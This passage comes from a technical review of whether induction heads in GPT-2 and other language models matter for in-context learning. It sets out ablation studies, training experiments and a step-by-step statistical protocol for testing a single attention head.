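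The results were different when the metric was the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, which include GPT-2 small, removing induction heads or function-vector heads had no more effect than removing random heads. In models about the size of GPT-2 medium or larger, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as model size increased.

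The high-scoring heads in the larger GPT-2 models may therefore help with predictions late in a text even if they add little to few-shot accuracy. The result for GPT-2 small also shows that few-shot accuracy can be an insensitive measure, since removing that model's top five heads destroys most of its ability to copy a random block.

### Evidence that induction heads do matter

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Their main tasks use patterns that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. In one, the examples label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it is random. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by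 a profession.

They ranked heads by induction score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) with averages. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated pair | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
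| Llama-3-8B, repeated final letter | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, fruit and animal | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated pair | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated final letter | 88.5 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 87.1 |

The largest loss was 31.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 when Crosbie and Shutova removed random heads from the same layers. Saturation probably makes the fruit-and-animal task look much less dependent on these heads than it is. When they removed the top 3%, accuracy on this task fell by 30.0 points, compared with 1.1 for random heads.

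They found similar effects on ordinary language tasks, where they measured how much more accurate the model was with ten examples than with none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B cut this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

The fourth column of the table comes from attention knockout. For the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova stopped the top heads from attending to the labels, line breaks and colons that had directly followed similar tokens, and left the rest of their attention alone. In Llama-3-8B, this hurt performance almost as much as removing the heads. This is good evidence that the heads contribute through something like their induction pattern rather than an unrelated function.

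The knockout is weaker evidence for literal induction. The last token before the answer is a colon, and each earlier label also follows a colon, so a literal induction head would attend to "Foo" and "Bar" alike. Choosing correctly requires some preference for the label that fits. Blocking attention to the labels could also prevent a function-vector head from summarising the task, so the knockout doesn't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

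In InternLM2-20B, blocking the heads' induction pattern usually did more damage than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern. Another possible reason is that a blocked head shifts its attention to other tokens and outputs misleading information, whereas removing a head replaces its output with an average.

### Why the results differ

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier studies credited induction heads with few-shot learning: the metric, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and model size. They consider the metric the most important. Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This drop depends heavily on how repetitive the text is, and a model can improve on it without getting better at learning tasks from examples. Model size matters because much of the early work used small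 models, where induction heads account for a larger share of the effect.

These two reasons explain the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, but not the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy directly and used models at least as large as any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads better explains the second disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt also found that ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads until they excluded function-vector heads.

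Even so, the overlap may not be enough to explain the 31.6-point drop. If it is as small in Llama-3-8B as in the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, only one or two of the ten heads removed would be among the top function-vector heads. Those one or two heads would have to account for most of the drop, unless heads with more moderate function-vector scores also contributed.

The choice of tasks probably matters as well. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is an arbitrary label that the model can copy from the prompt. Of the 45 tasks that Yin and Steinhardt list, 32 are "abstractive", meaning the model generally has to produce an answer that isn't in the question, such as a country's capital. Induction heads could easily matter for copying labels but not for abstractive tasks. Running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with function-vector heads excluded would help settle this.

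### Heads that change their role during training

The idea that some induction heads are left over from earlier in training comes partly from how heads develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

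Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. In the first, which they favour, induction is a simple early method that makes it easier to learn the better function-vector method, which then replaces it. This fits the order in which the heads appear, but it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. In the second, the heads keep doing induction, and their induction scores fall only because they divide their attention among more tasks. But function-vector heads without high induction scores also matter a great deal for few-shot accuracy, which counts against this explanation.

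Neither explanation shows that the remaining induction heads are unused. A head that changed its role would usually have lost its high induction score, so the typical candidates for unused induction heads are those that kept their scores. Yin and Steinhardt leave open what those heads do in a finished model. They also tracked only scores during training and performed their ablations on finished models, so a head that was once essential for few-shot learning could look the same in their data as one that never was.

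### Training with extra copying

If training can produce an induction pattern that the model doesn't need, encouraging the pattern should produce more of it without making the model more dependent on it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They call a mechanism "load-bearing" if performance depends on it, as opposed to a redundant by-product of training.

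One version of each model saw only natural text. The others also saw snippets containing 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, in reverse order, or in an order chosen by coin flip. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural examples on average, and this share fell steadily to zero. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation.

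The snippets strengthened induction in the smaller models. At 0.13 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had three heads with a measurable induction score, and the best-performing version with snippets had five. At 0.5 billion, the number rose from seven to eight. But at 1 billion it fell from 12 to six, which doesn't fit well with Sabry and Belz's conclusion that the snippets reliably increase induction activity.

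They then zeroed the highest-scoring heads in each layer and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy and, in brackets, the change from removing the same number of random heads in each layer.

| Training data | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
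| With forward copies | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With reversed copies | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

In every case, removing the high-scoring heads did more damage than removing random ones. The damage was greatest in the models trained only on natural text, so Sabry and Belz argue that the snippets spread induction over more redundant heads.

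The results for the smallest models are too noisy to support firm conclusions. The model trained on natural text got only 5.3% of answers right when intact, 4.1% without the high-scoring heads, and 6.2% without random heads. Removing random heads probably did not improve the model, so the 17% relative increase suggests roughly how much these figures can vary by chance. The average standard deviation for a single task was 0.9 points, although an average over 19 tasks should vary less.

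The controls also change the comparison at 0.5 billion parameters. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the loss is 10.4 points in the natural-text model and 14.1 points in the model with forward copies, so the model with forward copies depended more on its high-scoring heads. At 1 billion, the losses are 15.5 and 11.9 points, which does support Sabry and Belz.

Sabry and Belz intended to remove the top 2% of heads in each layer, but they always removed at least one head per layer. In the smallest model, this meant removing 12 of 144 heads, or 8.3%. Only three of those 12 had a measurable induction score in the natural-text version, so most of the heads they removed were not induction heads.

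The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a stronger induction pattern as a sign of a more important mechanism. It doesn't show that any of the extra heads were idle, since Sabry and Belz removed them only as a group. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and losing that text could by itself have weakened few-shot learning.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, did roughly the reverse. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. In the one they call Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once, they ignored the loss on any token that completes a repeated pair. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, they ignored the loss there whenever some earlier position $i$ satisfied

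$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)$$

Tokens that an induction head could predict correctly made up 31.7% of the training text. The model still received them as input but was not trained to predict them.

The Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Its few-shot results depended on the kind of task. Of 28 tasks where the answer was in the question, 19 showed a statistically significant difference, and the Hapax model did worse on 17 of those. Its accuracy at choosing the first of three items was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. But of 26 abstractive tasks, 17 showed a significant difference, and the Hapax model did better on nine of those. It named a country's capital correctly 42.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model.

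This supports the idea that induction heads matter mainly when the model can copy the answer. It also counts against the strongest version of Yin and Steinhardt's preferred explanation, that a model needs strong induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks from examples. A weaker version remains possible, because the Hapax model still formed some induction heads, including L8H5, which had an induction score near 1.

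Şahin and colleagues also found that the Hapax model improved less than the ordinary model between the 50th and 500th tokens overall, but slightly more when they counted only tokens that induction couldn't predict. This is further evidence that the usual version of this measure mostly reflects copying.

### Where an unrewarded pattern could come from

Training gave the Hapax model no incentive to copy, yet its ten highest-scoring heads still had an average induction score of 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the induction pattern arises easily once earlier heads provide information about previous tokens, which a model may need for other purposes, such as joining word fragments.

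They tested this by taking the output of layer 4 from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer contained a previous-token head, and inserting it into the same model at step 0, when all its weights were random. The highest induction score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Every head that scored above 0.10 after this change was also among the top five in the finished model, so some heads seem to be biased towards induction from the start.

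This is the most direct evidence for the by-product explanation. No training on copying had shaped the later heads, so their slight preference for the induction target must have come from their random weights and the information they received. But 0.122 is a low score, so although it shows how the pattern might begin, it doesn't show that a head could reach 0.9 without being useful.

Şahin and colleagues removed the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model one at a time and found that six had been lowering the probability of the correct token on repeated random text. Their training rule is a likely reason. When a position counts toward the loss and the current token has appeared before, the token that followed it earlier is certain to be wrong, so the model can reduce its loss by finding that token and making it less likely. These heads may have kept an induction pattern because it helped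 them avoid copying.

### Duplicated induction heads

The way a model is built can also increase its number of induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) compared three models that each apply 36 layers to their input. A standard model with about 3 billion parameters had all its layers from the start of training. A "grown" model started with four layers and gained more during training, as the researchers repeatedly duplicated a block of layers near the middle. A "looped" model passed its input through the same block of eight layers twice.

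The grown model's 12 highest-scoring heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the 12 came from two heads, L2H9 and L2H10. Duplication produced these copies, so they might seem likely to be redundant.

Yet the grown model depended on its induction heads more than the standard one did. Kapl and colleagues removed 1–20% of the heads in order of induction score, skipping the top 2% of function-vector heads. When they removed larger shares, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard model, and the improvement in loss from early to late tokens also shrank more. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt.

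They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in a text of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing induction heads grew with position, and in the grown and looped models it eventually exceeded the damage from removing function-vector heads. In the standard model, function-vector heads stayed more important throughout. A test on short texts could therefore understate what induction heads contribute.

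Together with Sabry and Belz's results, this suggests that the number of high-scoring heads is a poor guide to how much a model depends on them. A head that began as a copy isn't necessarily unused, because the copies continued to train separately and could have learned different functions. These group ablations don't show what each copy does.

### Is any GPT-2 head a leftover?

Showing that a head is a leftover would require evidence that it helped the model earlier in training, that it no longer does, and that its induction pattern remained. Such a head could persist because training does little to change a head that does no harm. None of these studies shows all three for a head in GPT-2. OpenAI released only the finished weights, so the history of any particular head is unknown.

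The closest evidence comes from a small model that Singh and colleagues trained, in which the extra induction heads seemed to speed up training. But those heads were redundant rather than inert, and the same may be true of the top five heads in GPT-2 medium.

In GPT-2 small, the evidence is against the leftover explanation for at least three of the five highest-scoring heads, because L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9 have the other uses described in the previous section. There is less evidence about L7H2 and L7H10 individually, but a lack of evidence for a use is not evidence that a head once had one and lost it.

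The explanation is more plausible for some heads in GPT-2 large and XL, but only because these models have many more heads and fewer studies have examined what they do. Yin and Steinhardt's result for XL makes it unlikely that its induction heads, as a group, are essential for few-shot learning across the tasks they tested. The heads could still matter for copying, for long-context prediction or through indirect effects.

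A better test would use a model with GPT-2's design and saved checkpoints, such as one of those Mistry and colleagues trained. A head would be a good candidate for a leftover if its induction score stayed high, but removing it did clear damage early in training and none later, even with its likely substitutes also removed.

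## A step-by-step test for a single head

A redundant head, a leftover from training and a head that works only on certain text can look the same in a single ablation. Telling them apart takes several measurements on the same head. L9H9 in GPT-2 medium is a good candidate for these measurements because it is one of the model's five highest-scoring heads. It is unrelated to the name mover L9H9 in GPT-2 small. Wang removed it only together with other heads, so its individual contribution is unknown.

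```
A     = L9H9, chosen using one set of prompts
texts = random repeats, natural repeats, ordinary text (all new)

1. score(A): induction score on new random blocks of several lengths
     low at some lengths        -> stop, not a reliable induction head
2. direct(A): what A adds directly to the correct token's logit
     positive -> copies;  negative -> opposes;  near 0 -> see step 5
3. alone(A): effect of ablating A, for each text
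     small on every text        -> go to step 4, no verdict yet
4. joint(A): effect of ablating S and A, minus effect of ablating S
     S = 4, 10, 20, then 40 other high-scoring heads
     above alone(A) and above control heads -> redundant
5. indirect(A): fall in logit from ablating A, minus direct(A)
     far from 0                 -> patch A's path to each later component
6. induction(A): effect of blocking only A's induction attention
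     close to alone(A)          -> its induction behaviour matters
     near 0, alone(A) large     -> A matters for another reason
```

Only the first step can end the test early. The ablation code is worth checking before starting. Huang ran automated tests to confirm that ablating a head zeroed only that head's numbers and that undoing the ablation restored the original output exactly.

### Score and direct effect

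Testing on new blocks of 25, 100 and 400 random tokens would show whether L9H9 ranked highly by luck or by attending a fixed distance back. Short matches, where only the current token has occurred before, are also useful to include because L5H1 in GPT-2 small mostly needs longer ones.

Direct logit attribution then shows whether the head raises or lowers the logit of the token it finds. The head copies if the effect is clearly positive, and may be a copy suppressor if it is clearly negative. A test based on the weights can check separately for copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues ran theirs on every head in GPT-2 medium, so a reader can compare L9H9 with the other 383.

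The head may still matter if its direct effect is near zero. For example, L5H5 and L6H9 help GPT-2 small choose between names without directly affecting the answer.

### Removing the head alone and with others

The next step is to ablate L9H9 alone on three kinds of text. Wang's form of mean ablation suits this step, with the average computed over the same kind of text as the test. The results should include the correct token's logit as well as the loss, because the loss can hide the head's contribution when the model is already confident.

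In natural text, testing only places where a phrase recurs with the same ending will always make induction look helpful. It is better to select positions by the preceding tokens alone. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* examines a music article in which "Newport Folk" appears first and "Newport Jazz" later. The intact two-layer model predicted "Folk" the second time, so weakening its induction improved its prediction of "Jazz". Results for repeats that continue as before should therefore be kept separate from results for repeats that don't.

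A small effect at this stage is common. Doan and colleagues found that ablating a single induction head in Llama-3.1-8B had minimal impact on prompts with a repeated pattern. Conditional ablation can then distinguish a redundant head from an idle one. This involves removing growing sets of other high-scoring heads before removing L9H9, while leaving the previous-token heads in place.

Control heads need the same test, because almost any head might matter more in a damaged model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose removing L9H9 raises the loss by 0.02 nats in the intact model and by 0.60 after removing 20 other heads, while removing a control head raises it by an average of 0.01 and 0.05. L9H9 would then be redundant. If removing a control head from the damaged model also raised the loss by 0.60, the result would be little evidence about L9H9 in particular.

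### Following the head's output

If the total fall in the logit differs from the direct effect, later components are involved. L9H9 can send information to the queries, keys and values of 224 heads in layers 10 to 23, and to 15 MLPs. That makes 687 paths, so it makes sense to test whole layers first, then single components only in the layers that show an effect.

You can also ablate L9H9 while keeping attention patterns fixed, as in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If ordinary ablation does much more damage than this version, L9H9 probably helps determine where later heads attend.

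The replacement for a head's output determines which information the test removes. On prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 small normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added noise to the number that heads L5H6 and L6H1 read, the rate fell to 82.5% for L5H6 and 83.9% for L6H1. When they swapped in a different number, the rate stayed at about 88% for both. The heads may register that the token is a number, which a swap can't reveal because the new token is also a number.

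Replacing an induction head's output with its output from a different repeated block changes which token the head copies but preserves any general signal that text is repeating. Using output from text with no repetition removes both the token information and the general signal. The choice matters in GPT-2 small, where Stolfo and colleagues replaced the top induction head's output with its average during repetition, which removes information about specific tokens. The activation of neuron 2378, which lowers the model's confidence on repeated text, fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron seems to depend mostly on the general signal.

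Mean ablation over repeated blocks also has this weakness. The average keeps part of the general signal, so a head that matters mainly through that signal could look unused. Repeating the ablation with output from text that doesn't repeat is a way to check for such a role.

### Blocking only the induction attention

Ablating L9H9 shows whether the head matters. It doesn't show whether the induction pattern is the reason, because the ablation also removes everything the head reads from other positions. To separate the two, split the head's output at position $i$ into what it reads from the induction target $t$ and what it reads from everywhere else:

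$$h_i = \underbrace{A_{it}\,v_t}_{\text{induction part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \ne t} A_{ij}\,v_j}_{\text{the rest}}, \qquad v_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$$

One can then measure how much the loss rises, in nats, after removing the whole head, only the induction part, and only the rest. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Whole head | Induction part only | The rest only | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
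| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | The induction behaviour matters |
| 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.36 | The head matters for another reason |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.27 | The two parts largely cancel |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Neither part matters on this text |

The third row shows why it is worth blocking the induction attention even when ablating the whole head seems to have no effect. Ablation would remove a useful part and a harmful part together, and their effects could cancel out.

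To remove the induction part, one can subtract $A_{it}v_t$ or replace it with its average. The alternative is attention knockout, which Crosbie and Shutova used. Because knockout increases the remaining attention shares, the head then writes

$$h_i^{\text{blocked}} = \frac{h_i - A_{it}\,v_t}{1 - A_{it}}$$

The distortion is greatest for the heads with the highest scores. If L9H9 puts 0.9 of its attention on the target, knockout multiplies its other attention weights by ten. This matters little if the other attention was on the first token, but otherwise the head's output may be misleading. Agreement between the two methods would make the result more convincing.

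Even a clear result can be misread in natural text, because a head may attend to the induction target for another reason. For example, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) identifies L18H5, another of GPT-2 medium's five highest-scoring heads, as a mover head, which copies the right name into the answer when a sentence mentions two people. If a name happened to follow an earlier occurrence of the current word, blocking that link would disrupt name moving and look like evidence for induction. One way to check is to change the word before the target so that it no longer matches; if the head still attends to the target, it isn't doing induction there.

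The opposite mistake is also possible, because "the rest" can include other forms of copying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that L1H5, an induction head in their two-layer model, also does what they call parroting, which means copying earlier words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Parroting would count as part of "the rest". Fuzzy induction would too, unless one also blocks the tokens that followed similar words.

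Finally, if L9H9 matters only when other heads have been removed, its induction attention should also be blocked with those heads removed. In the intact model, those heads would hide the effect of blocking it, just as they hide the effect of removing L9H9.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how the head found its target, which blocking an attention link doesn't show. The researcher states which inputs each part of the model needs, then replaces the activations in the parts and routes that supposedly don't matter with activations from another text. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay the same. Path patching is a simpler version of this method. Causal scrubbing can also test claims about which feature of an input matters, by swapping in only texts that share the feature.

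Researchers applied causal scrubbing to L1H5 and L1H6, the induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used web text and scored the model only after words for which induction tends to help. Its loss there was 0.160 nats. When the two heads received an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213, so the heads were worth 0.053 nats. If $L$ is the loss under a hypothesis, the share recovered is

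$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.053}$$

The table gives the share for each hypothesis, first applied separately to the heads' queries, keys and values, then to all three at once.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit: the current token, the previous-token head and the attended token | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the same tokens through other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
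| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but those three heads always attend to the current token itself | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| As in the fifth row, with the previous-token head's attention sorted into typical and atypical cases | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

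The textbook circuit explains what these heads copy much better than it explains where they attend. Much of the improvement came from letting the heads match on several tokens. The fourth hypothesis recovered the most, but it is less specific because it leaves four first-layer heads running normally. The last two recovered nearly as much and are more specific about what those heads do. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

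*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* reports lower shares for a model with the same layout, rising from the 28.2% mentioned earlier to 73.5% for the final version of the hypothesis. Its measure was stricter because it averaged the size of the change in loss at each token, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel out as they can in an ordinary average. The final version included parroting, which accounted for 18.3 points of the improvement.

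A high share recovered can also mislead when several heads do the same job. If ten identical heads decide an answer by majority vote, an explanation that includes only six of them will seem complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recovered 98.0% of the effect with eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on the prompts about numbers, but this doesn't show that the other 136 are unused. For the same reason, an explanation of copying in GPT-2 medium could score well without L9H9 even if that head contributes.

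It is easier to recover a high share of the improvement on repeated random blocks because the baseline loss is so high. GPT-2 medium's loss falls by about 12.4 nats when a block repeats, so an explanation that recovers 95% of that drop still leaves 0.6 nats unexplained, three times the intact model's loss on the second block.

To apply to GPT-2, the hypotheses in the table would also need to include its MLPs. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly their weights connect to the five highest-scoring heads. Ablating the top 100 neurons removed only 0.6% of the induction gain, but ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Many neurons therefore seem to support induction a little.

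### Prompts, intervals and controls

L9H9 needs new test prompts because it may have been selected by chance. Huang guarded against this risk by choosing heads on one half of the data and testing them on the other. The risk turned out to be small in that experiment, since the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves. But Huang tried only one split, and effects closer to zero will be less stable.

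Smaller effects take more prompts to detect. Wang used 32, and drawing new ones changed the results for GPT-2 small by up to 1.1 percentage points, which is accurate enough for an effect of 60.8%. But removing all five top heads from GPT-2 medium reduced the gain by only 4.7%, an average of less than one point per head, so 32 prompts could easily be too few to test L9H9 alone.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the effect. Each round draws as many prompts as the test set contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and recomputes the effect. After about 2,000 rounds, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each round should use the same prompts for the intact and ablated models, and it should resample whole prompts because tokens in the same prompt aren't independent.

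Huang measured an average effect of 0.412 nats on 100 test prompts, with an interval from 0.353 to 0.474. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of prompts, so estimating the effect to within 0.01 nats would take about 3,700 prompts if the variation between prompts stayed the same. An idle head's effect should vary less, so fewer prompts may be enough. It also helps to decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter.

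As with L5H5, one layer has too few control heads. There are only 15 other heads in L9H9's layer, so $p$ can't go below 0.06. Adding the heads in layers 8 and 10 gives 47 controls and lowers the minimum $p$ to 0.02, but those layers may differ in how sensitive they are.

Testing every head creates the opposite problem. If none of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads mattered, about 19 would still pass a 5% test by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Wang used to select connections between heads, limits the share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

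$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the first $k$ results, and setting $q = 0.05$ allows about 5% of them to be false. With 384 heads, a single result would need $p$ below 0.00013 to pass on its own. A test with 1,000 controls can't produce a $p$ below 0.001, so no head could pass unless at least eight reached that minimum.

Testing L9H9 also involves many comparisons, across several texts, sets of heads and paths. Deciding beforehand which comparisons will determine the verdict makes it less tempting to pick the most striking results. Surprising results need a second, larger run, like the one that weakened Huang's suggestive result on copying.

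### Why gradients can miss these heads

Attribution patching is a quick way to screen many heads. It estimates the effect of changing a head's output by $\delta$ from the slope of the readout $M$:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$$

One backward pass through the model gives the slope for every head at once, but the slope is a poor estimate of a head's effect where the readout has flattened out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases $f$ by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so a gradient taken there makes the input look almost irrelevant. Averaging the slope over the path from 0 to 1 corrects this.

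The loss flattens out in the same way when a model is confident. Its slope with respect to the correct token's logit is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that token. In the earlier example of three heads that each add 8 to the logit, the gradient predicts that removing all three would raise the loss by 0.00005 nats, but the actual increase would be 10.82 nats. Using the logit as the readout instead of the loss avoids this particular problem.

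In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two other reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is that attention also saturates. When only one key changes, the slope of the attention share $A$ is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 at a share of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99. Estimates for queries and keys are therefore least reliable in heads that attend most strongly to the induction target. To fix this, they recalculate the attention shares exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

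The other problem arises when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is −2.5, the total is 0.5, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 20% would reduce the estimated total to zero. Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation. They then confirm the leading candidates with real patching.

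*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that these errors affect L4H11, a head that matters for induction. When GPT-2 small chooses between names, L4H11 has the seventh-largest effect of any head, but attribution patching ranks it 27th and underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding a term for the curvature of the readout raises it to 12th. Zhang and Wang suggest checking any component for which the ratio of this term to the original estimate is above 0.3. For L4H11, the ratio is 1.32.

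Screening heads in GPT-2 saves little time because the models are small. Huang's whole experiment, including real ablations of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, took 199 seconds without a graphics processor. Gradients are more useful for choosing which of the 687 paths from L9H9 to test first.

### Learned gates

Single ablations and gradients both measure one head at a time. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all the heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keeps the model's weights fixed, and trains the gates so that the model predicts the right text. A head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value, so the method trains the gates twice from a shared starting point. One run slightly favours keeping heads, which gives $G^+$, and the other slightly favours removing them, which gives $G^-$.

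| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

A head labelled "irrelevant" here may still be in use. If two heads can do the same job, the run that favours removal may keep either one, and the other will look irrelevant. Nam and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models. On average across their tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but very few had the same role every time. On questions of syntax, for example, 68.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.4% were facilitating in all ten.

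This variation could help find redundant heads. One would train 384 gates for GPT-2 medium on repeated random blocks, using many seeds, and count how often L9H9 is kept despite the pressure to remove heads. If it is always kept, it is probably necessary. If it is kept only sometimes, other heads can probably replace it. If it is never kept, it may still be a weaker substitute for the heads that are kept.

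This is only a proposal, because Nam and colleagues didn't test GPT-2 or the copying of random tokens. Setting a gate to 0 is also zero ablation, so some heads may be kept only because the model depends on their constant output. The method is therefore better for choosing which heads to test together than for deciding whether a single head matters.

### From results to a verdict

A verdict applies only to the texts and readouts tested, so one head can have more than one verdict. For example, L9H9 might be redundant on random blocks but necessary for certain natural repeats. "No use found" is the hardest verdict to justify because it requires narrow intervals around zero at every step.

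| Verdict | Direct effect on the correct token | Ablated alone | Ablated with other high-scoring heads | Paths to later components | Only induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Usually positive | Loss clearly rises | Loss still rises, unless copying has already failed | May add to the effect | Similar rise if induction is the reason |
| Redundant | Positive, or positive only when other heads are missing | Loss barely changes | Extra rise, larger than for control heads | Later components may compensate | Loss rises once the substitutes are gone |
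| Used elsewhere | Depends on the text | Little change on random blocks, clear rise on other text | Little extra rise on random blocks | Depends on the text | Little change if the other use doesn't involve induction |
| Used indirectly | Near zero, or too small to explain the total | Loss or confidence changes | Varies | One or more paths carry most of the effect | Similar change if the pattern supplies the information |
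| Opposing | Negative | Loss falls on exact repeats, but may rise on ordinary text | Smaller fall, because there is less prediction to suppress | Other suppressing heads may take over | Loss falls on exact repeats |
| No use found | Near zero | Narrow interval around zero on every text | No more effect than control heads | No path with a clear effect | No change, even with likely substitutes gone |
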